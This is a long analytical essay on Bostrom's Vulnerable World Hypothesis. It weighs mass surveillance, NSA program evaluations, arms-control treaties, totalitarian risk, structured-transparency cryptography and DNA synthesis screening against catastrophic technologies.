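Showing that a system was this reliable would also be difficult. Testers could stage plots and count how many the system caught. To be 95 percent confident that it misses fewer than one in 78,000, they would need to stage about 234,000 plots and have the system catch all of them. The staged plots would also have to resemble real ones, and there are very few real ones to copy. Testing for false alarms is much easier because there are many innocent people to test the system on.

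The system could be far less reliable and still prevent devastation if each weapon destroyed only one city. If it stopped 99.9 percent of 8,200 attackers, about eight cities would be destroyed, and about 16 million people would die if each attack killed 2 million. That would be a historic disaster, but the death toll would be far below 15 percent of humanity. Universal surveillance reliable enough to protect civilization from easy nukes could therefore still fail against an easily made pathogen.

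### What evaluations of real programs found

No country has put cameras on its whole population, so the closest evidence comes from programs that collect communications on a large scale. The best documented is the US National Security Agency (NSA) program that collected telephone records, which began in secret in late 2001. A court approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act from 2006, and Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed it to the public in 2013. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency within the US executive branch, examined the program with access to classified material and published the results in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014).

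The NSA collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies and kept them for five years. The records listed the numbers, time and duration of each call but not what people said. To search them, an analyst needed a "seed" number, and one of 22 officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that the number was connected to terrorism. The analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed, the contacts of those numbers, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one seed would lead to about a million numbers. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the Board chairman's testimony to Congress, explains that in 2012 the court also let the NSA automate these searches. The NSA's database periodically searched outward from all approved seeds and stored the results together.

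The intelligence agencies gave PCLOB a list of 54 counterterrorism successes involving Section 215 or Section 702, a separate law on foreign communications. Twelve involved telephone records, and the Board sorted these by how the records had helped, placing some in more than one category. In seven cases the records added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots. In five they indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no American connection, and in four they helped investigators set priorities quickly. In one case they arguably identified an unknown suspect, who had sent money to a foreign terrorist organization but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The Board knew of no case in which the telephone records program had directly contributed to discovering an unknown plot or disrupting an attack. It concluded that the program had "shown minimal value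 in safeguarding the nation from terrorism".

The Board accepted that bulk collection was faster than requesting records one number at a time and reached further into the past, but it saw little evidence that these advantages had produced results investigators could not have obtained otherwise. It also warned that a program might be useful without ever supplying a decisive clue, because intelligence work is cumulative. According to Medine, two of the five members disagreed with some of the analysis.

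The evaluation is strong evidence that collecting everyone's telephone records added little to targeted investigation, but much weaker evidence about the Panopticon. Every search of those records started from a number that already looked suspicious, and a person who plans an attack alone and calls nobody about it leaves nothing useful in them. The Panopticon would watch what people do, without needing a suspect first.

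Targeted collection did better. Under Section 702, the NSA collects the content of particular foreigners' calls and emails abroad, including their communications with Americans. The Board reviewed the program in July 2014 and found that it had helped to identify previously unknown terrorists and keep them out of the country, and had supported about 20 existing investigations, as The Washington Times (2014) reported. The Board was not surprised by this success, since the agency had a reason to target each person.

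In 2023 all five members of the Board favored renewing Section 702 for its intelligence value, though they disagreed on much else, according to the legal publication Lawfare. The value of searching the collected data for information about Americans was less clear. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of these searches, quotes the Board's finding that the FBI "struggled" to give examples of their unique value in criminal investigations. By April 2026 the Board's staff viewed the searches more favorably. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog that argued for renewal, the staff learned of several threats to life and infrastructure that the searches had helped to stop, and almost two-thirds of the President's Daily Brief contained information from Section 702. The Board had only one member at the time, which raised doubts about its independence, as Nextgov's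 *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) describes.

The telephone program depended on analysts or automated searches following links from known numbers. By 2026, AI models could transcribe speech, read messages in many languages and describe what people are doing in a video, so they could examine every recording without starting from a known number. This makes the Panopticon's second step technically plausible, although plotters would still be rare. The public statistics concern searches for particular people. According to Nextgov, the FBI searched Section 702 data for Americans 7,413 times in 2025, compared with 5,518 times in 2024 and more than 57,000 in 2023. These counts don't measure how often AI analysis finds an unknown attacker or how many innocent people it flags, and the Panopticon depends on both rates.

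### Building the system in advance

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to build universal surveillance if governments waited until a black ball appeared. A reliable system would take many years to build, on top of the time needed to win political support, and the warning might be very short. He imagines a leading laboratory publishing an article, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result for mass destruction. Governments might then have only hours or days to act.

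The danger of waiting depends on the weapon. Suppose easy nukes appeared, a tenth of the remaining plotters acted each year, and one attempt in ten succeeded. If governments took three years to build the Panopticon, about 220 cities would be destroyed first, though the loss of the first few would create overwhelming support for the project. With a pathogen that kills billions, there might be no warning before the catastrophe.

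Bostrom therefore suggests that governments could build the capacity for surveillance and interception early but use very little of it until a threat appears. He quotes an objection by Julian Sanchez, a writer on privacy, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the authorities switch on only with a warrant. Sanchez argues that officials might respect the law for years, but such a system would be difficult to dismantle and too powerful in the hands of someone who panicked or wanted to abuse it. The telephone program partly supports him. It ran for more than a decade before the public learned of it, but Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015, so a democracy can shut down a surveillance program.

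Bostrom accepts that a universal surveillance system would create a real danger of "turnkey totalitarianism", but says its designers could require several independent parties to consent before it operates. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis, and that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting for protection against Type-1 threats.

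A standby system would also need tags already on people's necks, trained software and a full staff of officers to work within hours, so it would closely resemble a system in use. When it was activated, someone would have to tell the software and the officers what to look for, which could mean explaining the weapon. If 171,000 officers learned how to make it and one person in a million were willing to use it, there would be a 16 percent chance that at least one officer was willing. Screening and monitoring the officers would reduce this risk. Keeping the explanation from them would remove it, but they would then have trouble telling a real alarm from a false one.

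The choice can be written as a rough inequality. Let p be the yearly chance that a black ball appears with too little warning to build the system, s the chance that a standby system then prevents devastation, and q the yearly chance that the standby system leads to a totalitarian regime that would not otherwise have arisen. Let D and T be the losses from devastation and totalitarianism, and C the yearly cost of the system. Building early is worthwhile if

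p × s × D > q × T + C

If D and T are equal, C is negligible and s is one half, then p must be more than twice q. Bostrom estimates neither. His argument about calm times implies that q might be very small or even negative, because states may end up with nearly full surveillance anyway. Cameras and data analysis keep getting cheaper, and people accept monitoring for convenience or to prevent crimes such as child abuse. The argument is much weaker for a country that would otherwise never build such a system, because the whole risk of having one then counts toward q.

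## Global governance and states that refuse to join

Perfect surveillance in one country does not stop plotters in another. Suppose every state except one stops all its would-be attackers, and the exception, a state of 10 million people, refuses to monitor anyone. If one person in a million is willing to attack and one attempt in ten succeeds, this state has about ten attackers, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. With easy nukes, the expected loss is one city. With a pathogen that kills billions, one small state's refusal makes the devastation of civilization more likely than not. Plotters from monitored countries could also move there.

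Bostrom accepts that a state might have respectable reasons for refusing to join, such as a constitutional right to privacy, and might be well governed in every other way. He still calls such a state a "delinquent member of the international community" and compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Nearly every state would therefore have to join. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations independently had a 99 percent chance of joining, the chance of all of them joining would be about 14 percent. Their decisions wouldn't be fully independent, because the states that had joined would press the others hard. But nine states have nuclear weapons, and trying to force surveillance on one of them could start the kind of war that global governance is meant to prevent.

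Domestic policing also doesn't change states' incentives toward each other. Watching its own citizens doesn't reduce a government's fear that a rival will strike first. Bostrom suggests that stronger social control may even have worsened wars, because the bloodiest ones depended on governments that could tax, conscript and persuade whole populations. Better surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but he finds it equally plausible that it would worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities if there were no reliable way to settle international disputes. In Type-2b cases, a state with perfect surveillance could enforce any limit on emissions, but it would still gain by leaving the emissions cuts to other states.

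### Treaties or a dominant power

Bostrom considers global governance strong only if it works even when a state has strong reasons to cheat or never sign. In the safe first strike scenario, a global institution could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons and give inspectors any access they needed. It could also keep its own nuclear arsenal in case a state secretly rebuilt one.

Bostrom sees two possible routes to global governance. States could create powerful multilateral institutions, or one superpower could become dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency. Imposing a scheme might be faster than negotiating one, but he points out that a country able to do so would already be governing the world in a weak sense.

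The argument requires less than a full world government. The institution or superpower must be able to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction, regulate the development of possible black balls, and manage the very worst problems of shared resources. States could still disagree about trade or migration. The VWH does not by itself require the enforcer to use only fully legitimate means, though Bostrom says there may be other reasons to want this. Agreement is still difficult because governments are least willing to give up control over vital security.

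### What treaties have achieved

The United States came closest to being the dominant power Bostrom describes between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It chose to negotiate, and in March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, then Under Secretary of State, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority. The committee's ideas became the basis of the Baruch Plan, which the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations on 14 June. Lewis-Jones's *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* quotes Baruch telling the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead".

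Under these proposals, nations would have surrendered the technology to an international organization that controlled the raw materials and had a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. Russell had asked for something close to this the previous November. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that the proposals were taken seriously because of the shock of the bomb and the sense of international crisis. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the weapons first. Either order would have left one side vulnerable during the transition. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and Bostrom notes that it would have succeeded within another year or two even without its spies.

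Governments settled for limiting the number of nuclear states. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences describes in *Nuclear Weapons in a Changing Global Order* how the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and most states had joined by the end of the Cold War. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects countries for secret nuclear facilities. Its inspectors report to a board of 35 member states, which can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the agency cannot punish anyone itself. The Council can impose sanctions or use force, but each of its five permanent members has nuclear weapons and a veto. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

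Nine nuclear states are tolerable because governments keep the weapons mainly to deter one another, but if nine states each failed to control an easily made pathogen, the result would probably be devastating. Inspectors would also have a harder job with an easily made weapon than they do with nuclear ones. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) points out that nuclear technology depends on specific materials found in only some parts of the world, and that atomic bombs are expensive to build and difficult to hide.

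The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, deals with weapons much closer to a Type-1 black ball. It binds 189 countries but has no independent inspection body, as Prior (2026) stresses in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*. The Soviet Union joined and secretly ran a huge weapons program anyway. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president acknowledged the military's role only in 1992. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets. Inspectors and freedom officers would face the same difficulty, because much of the work on a biological weapon looks like ordinary biology.

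Bostrom recommends strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention as a partial measure. In the more recent *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that new measures must also cover risks from AI and attacks on agriculture and equipment.

Bargaining can take years even after a disaster. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, more than five years after Covid-19 appeared, but states cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogen samples. Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing* describes the deadlock in May 2026. Richer countries wanted rapid access to samples and genetic data, while poorer ones wanted enforceable guarantees that they would receive the resulting vaccines. The talks were still going on in September, according to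 the WHO. The delay supports Bostrom's case for starting before a black ball appears.

He also gives a counterexample to his pessimism, the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Under this treaty, countries phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. A fairly small number of companies made them, and industry found affordable substitutes. Scientists could also detect cheating by measuring the air. When emissions of the banned CFC-11 unexpectedly rose after 2012, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which made refusing to join expensive.

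Bostrom imagines a harder case in which CFCs were far more useful to industry and their damage to the climate was dramatic but delayed. Governments would have had to give up more, with less visible evidence of harm. The table compares the real cases with three kinds of black ball.

| Technology | Who has to comply | Can others see a violation? | Is there a cheap substitute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A small number of manufacturers | Yes, by measuring the air | Yes |
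| Nuclear weapons | Governments able to get scarce materials | Often, because the plants are large | Partly, if an ally offers protection |
| Biological weapons | Governments and their laboratories | Rarely | No |
| Easily made pathogen (Type-1) | Almost everyone | Rarely | No, because the attacker wants destruction |
| Safe first strike (Type-2a) | A few governments | Only if the weapons are hard to hide | Partly, if each side can protect its forces |
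| Worse global warming (Type-2b) | Billions of users, but far fewer fuel producers | Mostly | Only if clean energy is cheap |

The easily made pathogen has none of the features that helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, though worse global warming could have most of them. Preventing a safe first strike would require agreement among only a few governments, but so did the Baruch Plan, which failed. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet by Bostrom's estimate the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and it achieved only limited disarmament.

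*Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* argues from the atomic talks of the 1940s and the climate talks of 1987–1992 that treating either danger as a threat to humanity's survival called the system of sovereign states into question. That system in turn pushed negotiators to see the danger as something humanity could live with indefinitely. A black ball could be frightening enough to change this, but Bostrom doubts that we can rely on it.

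### Hanson's reply

In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. He acknowledges that Bostrom doesn't claim this, but says many people in the technology industry do. Hanson says he has never seen a data series showing that small groups can do more harm than before with guns, germs, hacking or anything else. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who compared weapons by an index of theoretical lethality. The AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

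The lack of a trend is a fair reason to doubt that a Type-1 black ball is close. It is weaker evidence that one will never come, because if nuclear weapons had been easy to make, they would have appeared in a single step after centuries without a trend. It is also little reassurance about states, which can afford the support teams. In Sandberg's data, the lethality of the weapons themselves rose faster and faster up to the hydrogen bomb.

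Hanson also worries about relying heavily on governance to deal with extreme scenarios, and thinks the legal saying "bad cases make bad law" may apply here. Some unlikely disasters call for more governance and others for less, and nobody knows how to weigh them against each other. For example, if p and q in the inequality for building surveillance early could each be ten times higher or lower than the best guess, their ratio could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. Hanson adds that governments seem to handle extreme scenarios especially badly, and cites their response to alarming predictions about nanotechnology.

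Bostrom says little about the dangers of stronger governance because he considers them well known. Hanson replies that anyone looking for unfamiliar benefits should look equally hard for unfamiliar dangers. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he warns that a world government might rot, "commit civilizational suicide" or forbid the colonization of the universe, and that a competent one might pursue bad values. He isn't opposed to governance as such, but he would give priority to improving its quality so that it brings more benefits and fewer harms.

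In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis," Bostrom asks for only a narrow set of powers and leaves others to weigh their benefits against their risks. He concedes in a note that stronger policing or global governance could make the world more vulnerable overall, for example if leaders with more power made more foolish decisions.

### Who decides for humanity

Hanson doubts that global governance would work well, while scholars of international security have asked whose interests it would serve. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, argues that security policy should protect humankind, because treating threats to civilization as national security matters could make them worse. Ćirković lists Sears among those who have critically discussed Bostrom's proposals, but Sears and Bostrom agree on this danger. In Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario, each government endangers everyone by trying to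 protect its own country.

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that shifting the focus of security from the nation to humanity solves the problem. They write mainly about Sears, but call the VWH the most dramatic sign yet of where an uncritical embrace of security thinking may lead. Powerful groups have often decided who counts as fully human, and have committed violence in the name of humanity and civilization. Whoever defines the threat to humanity can choose the emergency measures, so a global security elite could pursue its own interests in humanity's name. They also distinguish a threat, which is direct and looming, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. If governments use emergency powers against mere possibilities, it is hard to see when they would give up those powers.

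Some of this criticism misses Bostrom's position. The policing he describes would suppress only acts that a very large majority strongly rejects. Ćirković thinks Hobson and Corry misunderstood Bostrom, since his suggested measures increase the risk of totalitarianism only in proportion to the threat.

But this defense is incomplete. Bostrom suggests that states may need to build the capacity before anyone has identified a particular threat to which the measures could be proportionate. The majority he describes also includes "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", which gives extra influence to people who already have power. And his dominant superpower could impose its scheme in an emergency without a vote by the countries affected. He doesn't say who would declare the emergency, which is the question Hobson and Corry raise.

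### Hardening against states and everyday incentives

Defenses can reduce the need for agreement in a Type-2a case. Each Cold War superpower could protect its ability to retaliate without the other's permission. Bostrom compares several ways of protecting it. Keeping bombers constantly in the air was expensive and increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorized attack. Hardened missile silos could protect one side's weapons, but enough of them would threaten the other side with a first strike. Submarines worked better, and the mobile launchers the Soviet Union deployed in 1985 also helped. Better sensors, drones and AI now threaten to expose such forces, especially those of states with small arsenals.

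A few governments have hardened their weapons against attack but left their cities exposed. Protecting cities can make a first strike more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one side builds a shield that can stop 100. The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, but if its owner strikes first and destroys 900 warheads, it can stop the remaining 100. Vaccines could have a similar effect in a biological war if a government kept them for its own people, but not if they were available to everyone, so sharing a defense widely can matter as much as having one.

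Decentralized technology has more to offer against Type-2b vulnerabilities. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction X of annual income and devastates civilization if half of humanity takes it. He guesses that an X of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt half the world. If the threshold were 1 percent, making people twice as altruistic would raise it to 2 percent, which would prevent disaster only when the saving was between 1 and 2 percent.

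A clean substitute reduces the saving from polluting. For someone who earns $10,000 a year, a dirty fuel that saves $300 a year is worth 3 percent of income. If cheaper clean energy cuts the saving to $20, that falls to 0.2 percent, which might still tempt many people. Once clean energy costs less than the dirty fuel, people have no financial reason to pollute, and even states that refuse to sign a treaty gain by switching. Many competing companies can work on this without a global authority, but they have to succeed before too much damage accumulates. In the worse global warming scenario, they would have far less time.

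## Abuse of surveillance power and designs meant to limit it

A government that could find every would-be bomber could also find every dissident, because a future ruler would only have to change what the software looks for. Bostrom concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is a danger.

Constant monitoring could cause harm even without a dictator. Bostrom accepts that an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on every part of life, because people with unpopular beliefs could no longer stay anonymous. People who think everything they say is recorded may also stick to bland, safe opinions. A world government would add a single point of failure. If an extreme ideology or special interest captured it, people would have no better-run country to compare it with.

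### How long a tyranny could last

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers whether a totalitarian regime could last. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but the worst periods were fairly short. Hitler's rule ended in under thirteen years because he lost a war. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Totalitarianism is hardly a global catastrophic risk if such regimes are bound to soften, but it is one of the most important if humanity was lucky that these periods were short.

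Caplan's explanation, in the excerpts he published in Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, is the problem of succession: a regime lasts only if each new leader is as committed as the last. A regime with free rivals falls behind unless it lets its future leaders learn from abroad, but what they see there weakens their commitment. A totalitarian world government would have no free countries to compete with. Caplan therefore considers movement toward world government the great political danger, and any technology that helps solve the succession problem the great technological danger.

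This makes combining Bostrom's two remedies more dangerous than using either alone. Domestic surveillance weakens internal resistance and global governance weakens foreign rivalry, so using both weakens two checks on abuse, while using one leaves the other check in place. The danger would be smaller if member states stayed free to govern themselves differently, as Bostrom's narrow version of global governance allows.

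In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan quotes his estimate of a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand, or about half a percent per century if spread evenly. He worries that exaggerated fears of doom could become an excuse for creating one, and says the history of totalitarianism shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated". His concern is a good reason to demand strong evidence of a threat, but it doesn't help much with a black ball that gives no warning.

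The career advice organization 80,000 Hours puts the risk much lower in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*. It reasons that a totalitarian regime would have to emerge, dominate much of the world, and then entrench itself indefinitely. Its simplified calculation multiplies a 10 percent chance that some AI system gives its owner a decisive advantage, a 3 percent chance that the owner is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1 percent chance that the owner then entrenches its rule forever. The result is about 1 in 33,000. In *David Althaus's Shortform*, Althaus says he thinks the chance of a regime controlling a non-trivial share of humanity's future is considerably higher, though he hasn't thought about it much.

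Caplan's estimate is more than 1,500 times as high, partly because he asks about a regime lasting a thousand years rather than forever. Neither figure measures how much a surveillance system built to prevent catastrophes would add to the risk.

### How officials have misused surveillance

Recorded abuses range from individual snooping to mass detention. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told Congress of twelve confirmed cases since 2003 in which employees had deliberately misused the agency's systems, several of them to spy on partners or former partners. That is a small number for an agency of that size, but it includes only detected cases.

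Spying on political targets is more serious. In the 1960s the FBI wiretapped Martin Luther King Jr. and sent him an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. A court opinion released in 2023 described FBI employees improperly searching Section 702 data for information about people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A court or a congressional inquiry eventually exposed the conduct in these cases.

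The existing system closest to the Panopticon has no such check. Police in China's Xinjiang region combine data from cameras, phones and checkpoints in the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch reverse engineered the platform's police app in 2019 and found that it flagged lawful behavior, such as using a lot of electricity or rarely talking to neighbors. Police investigated the people flagged and sent some to detention camps.

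The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell abruptly after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013. This suggests that some people avoided lawful reading because they thought they might be watched, although the study didn't measure how much they changed what they said.

Nielsen is surprised that surveillance hasn't done more harm. He writes that Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet Apple, Google, Microsoft and the NSA seem to have done relatively little harm to individuals. He doesn't claim there are no abuses. These cases suggest that the amount of data matters less than who can punish the people holding it. This is modest reassurance, because a surveillance system built under good institutions may outlast them.

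### When surveillance would be worth the risk

The inequality for building a standby system early is a special case of a more general one. Surveillance is worthwhile only if

(fall in the probability of devastation) × D > (rise in the probability of lasting tyranny) × T + C

where D, T and C are the same losses and running cost as before. To compare them, we can measure all three in years of life for the whole population, over a decision that covers the next century.

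Suppose devastation means a pathogen that kills half of humanity and each victim loses 40 years, so D is 20. Suppose a tyranny lasts 1,000 years and destroys a quarter of each year's value, so T is 250. Surveillance costs 1 percent of income for 100 years. If we count that as 1 percent of each year's value, which is probably an overestimate, C is 1. If surveillance cuts the chance of devastation from 30 to 5 percent and raises the chance of tyranny from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, the benefit is 0.25 × 20 = 5, and the loss is 0.01 × 250 + 1 = 3.5. Each of the other rows of the table changes one assumption.

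| Case | Devastation avoided | Tyranny added | Running cost | Worthwhile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |
| Running cost doubles | 5 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |
| The tyranny lasts 50 years | 5 | 0.1 | 1 | Yes |
| The tyranny lasts 10,000 years | 5 | 25 | 1 | No |
| Surveillance adds 2 points to the chance of tyranny | 5 | 5 | 1 | No |
| Surveillance cuts the chance of devastation from 3 to 0.5 percent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | No |
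| The pathogen kills 15 percent of humanity | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | No |
| The pathogen kills everyone and ends 1,000 years of human life | 250 | 2.5 | 1 | Yes |

The running cost matters little unless the other terms nearly balance. The result depends mostly on how long each disaster lasts and on how much surveillance changes the probability of each, which nobody can estimate well. Someone who thinks a black ball could cause extinction will accept a much higher risk of tyranny than someone who expects civilization to recover from a black ball but not from a world dictatorship.

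The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A tyrannical world government that killed the same share of humanity would by itself cause what Bostrom defines as civilizational devastation.

The value of surveillance also depends on how much further it lowers the probability of devastation than the best alternative would. One participant in the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argued that very good vaccines or protective equipment might stop the same pandemic. If they cut the chance of devastation from 30 to 6 percent, surveillance could remove at most the remaining 6 percentage points. That reduction is worth 1.2 in the starting case, which barely covers the running cost of surveillance.

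A regime that took over the system might not keep using it well, either. Bayesian Investor's review of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the book that contains Caplan's chapter, highlights the claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. A captured system might therefore still stop bomb makers but miss a new kind of threat.

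Bostrom's strongest reply, that a calm project might prevent a worse one begun in panic, concerns the rise in the probability of tyranny. Let a be the chance that the calm project leads to tyranny, b the chance that a crisis project does, and w the chance that a crisis project would otherwise happen. The net change is then

a − w × b

If a is 1 percent and b is 5 percent, the calm project reduces the risk of tyranny whenever w is above 20 percent. The NSA's telephone program ran for years before any court approved it, which supports the idea that crisis projects have weak safeguards.

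Bostrom's reply, however, works only if safeguards designed in calm conditions are hard to remove in an emergency. Otherwise, a government facing a terrible attack could suspend them and would have a far more powerful surveillance system than it could have built in a hurry.

### One query from request to answer

Bostrom's proposed safeguard is structured transparency. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) defines it as enforcing a chosen standard of who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. A bomb-sniffing dog is a simple example, since it can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

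Ordinary data sharing makes misuse hard to prevent. Anyone who receives a copy can misuse it. Useful facts usually come with irrelevant ones, as when someone who shows a driver's license to prove their age also reveals their address. An overseer who prevents misuse has to see everything, and so needs oversight too.

Trask and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know the average weight of newborns in a city. Suppose the city has three hospitals and 3,000 births.

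1. **Request.** The researcher submits one exact calculation. A research funder, a hospital association and a patients' rights group share control of the system, and the calculation can't run unless all three take part.
2. **Checking the data.** Each hospital adds a cryptographic signature to its data, which lets the researcher verify where the data came from without seeing any records.
3. **Hiding the data.** Each hospital splits its total birth weight into three random-looking numbers that add up to the total, and sends one to each controlling organization.
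4. **Calculating.** Each organization adds up the numbers it received. Only the three sums together give the answer.

| Kilograms | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder receives | 4,100 | −2,200 | 2,600 | 4,500 |
| Hospital association receives | −3,000 | 4,700 | −1,400 | 300 |
| Patients' group receives | 600 | 900 | 3,900 | 5,400 |
| Hospital's true total | 1,700 | 3,400 | 5,100 | 10,200 |

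5. **Protecting the answer.** Somebody who learned the exact total with and without one baby could subtract to find that baby's weight. The system therefore adds a random error of about 12 kilograms to the total, a technique called differential privacy. This changes the average by only about 4 grams.
6. **Proof.** The researcher receives the answer, about 3.4 kilograms, with cryptographic evidence that the system ran the requested calculation.

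Nobody outside a hospital has seen its patients' records, or even its total. An auditor could use similar methods to test the system without access to the data, which reduces the problem of overseeing the overseers.

Differential privacy works for computing averages but not for finding a plotter, because it hides whether any particular person is in the data. A private version of the Panopticon would need to analyze each encrypted video feed, release only a yes or no, and decrypt the footage after an alarm if several independent bodies agreed. In 2020 Trask and colleagues wrote that homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data that stay encrypted, took heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Analyzing everyone's video this way would be hard to do on Bostrom's budget of $140 per person per year.

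The consent rule also makes the system less reliable. Suppose five bodies hold keys, and each has a 10 percent chance of being controlled by an abusive government and a 2 percent chance of being unreachable during an alarm. If all five must agree, the chance of abuse is 1 in 100,000, but the system fails to respond to about 10 percent of alarms. If any three are enough, it fails only about once in 13,000 alarms, but the chance of abuse rises to about 0.9 percent. Even one failure in 13,000 is about six times the tolerable rate for an easily made pathogen. These figures assume that the bodies fail independently, and a government able to coerce all five could abuse the system under either rule. If the software produced millions of false alarms a day, the bodies would probably approve requests automatically, and requiring their consent would do little to prevent abuse.

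### What cryptography leaves to institutions

Cryptography can control who reads data, limit which calculations run, and prove that they ran correctly, but it can't determine whether a calculation is legitimate. Trask and colleagues point out that a malicious company could analyze people's online activity with perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them. They say designers must always ask for whom an information flow is "ideal".

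Cryptography cannot prevent some other problems. Key-holders can collude or give in to threats. Someone who has legitimately decrypted footage can copy it. A government could add a second, unencrypted camera, and no proof about the official system would reveal it. Courts, independent inspectors, a free press and elections that can remove the government would have to deal with these problems, but a would-be dictator would attack those same institutions.

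Nielsen's idea of "provably beneficial surveillance" is more ambitious because it covers the system's purpose as well as its workings. The system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing people's liberties, many kinds of privacy, and the freedom to develop most science and technology, all at least at today's level. Nielsen uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with mathematical proofs where they fit and strong practical safeguards elsewhere, since nobody can prove a theorem about the real world.

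Nielsen gives no design, but he is encouraged that most existing surveillance programs have little outside oversight, rarely divide the work among groups with different motives, and often face no effective competition, because designers could improve all three. For example, rival organizations could review the same alarm or compete to find each other's abuses. He also thinks surveillance is naturally more of a monopoly than computation is, which makes competition harder to arrange. The promise to suppress catastrophic risks would be as hard to verify as the Panopticon's reliability.

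### Controlling chokepoints

A middle course is chokepoint control, which means monitoring the relatively few suppliers of something an attacker needs. It would subject hundreds or thousands of companies to checks rather than 8.2 billion people, so it adds much less to the risk of tyranny. Controls on plutonium work this way. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

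Many laboratories already order DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. A company that screens its orders first checks the customer's identity, institution and delivery address. Its software then compares short stretches of the sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also compares the proteins the DNA would encode, because different sequences can encode the same protein. Harmless organisms share many genes with harmful ones, so a biologist reviews any match. If the concern remains, the company asks the customer about the purpose and safety approval of the work, and it can refuse the order or contact the authorities. Most false alarms are therefore resolved with a few emails, whereas a false alarm in the Panopticon would mean an officer watching someone at home.

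Screening of DNA orders can also use structured transparency. Customers want to keep their sequences secret, and a public list of dangerous sequences could help an attacker. SecureDNA, a free screening system, encrypts both the orders and the list. Separate servers each hold part of a key, so a company can learn whether an order matches the list without revealing the order or reading the list.

Screening of gene synthesis orders is incomplete. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a voluntary industry group, agree to screen both orders and customers, and the group estimates that they have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. The United Kingdom published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024.

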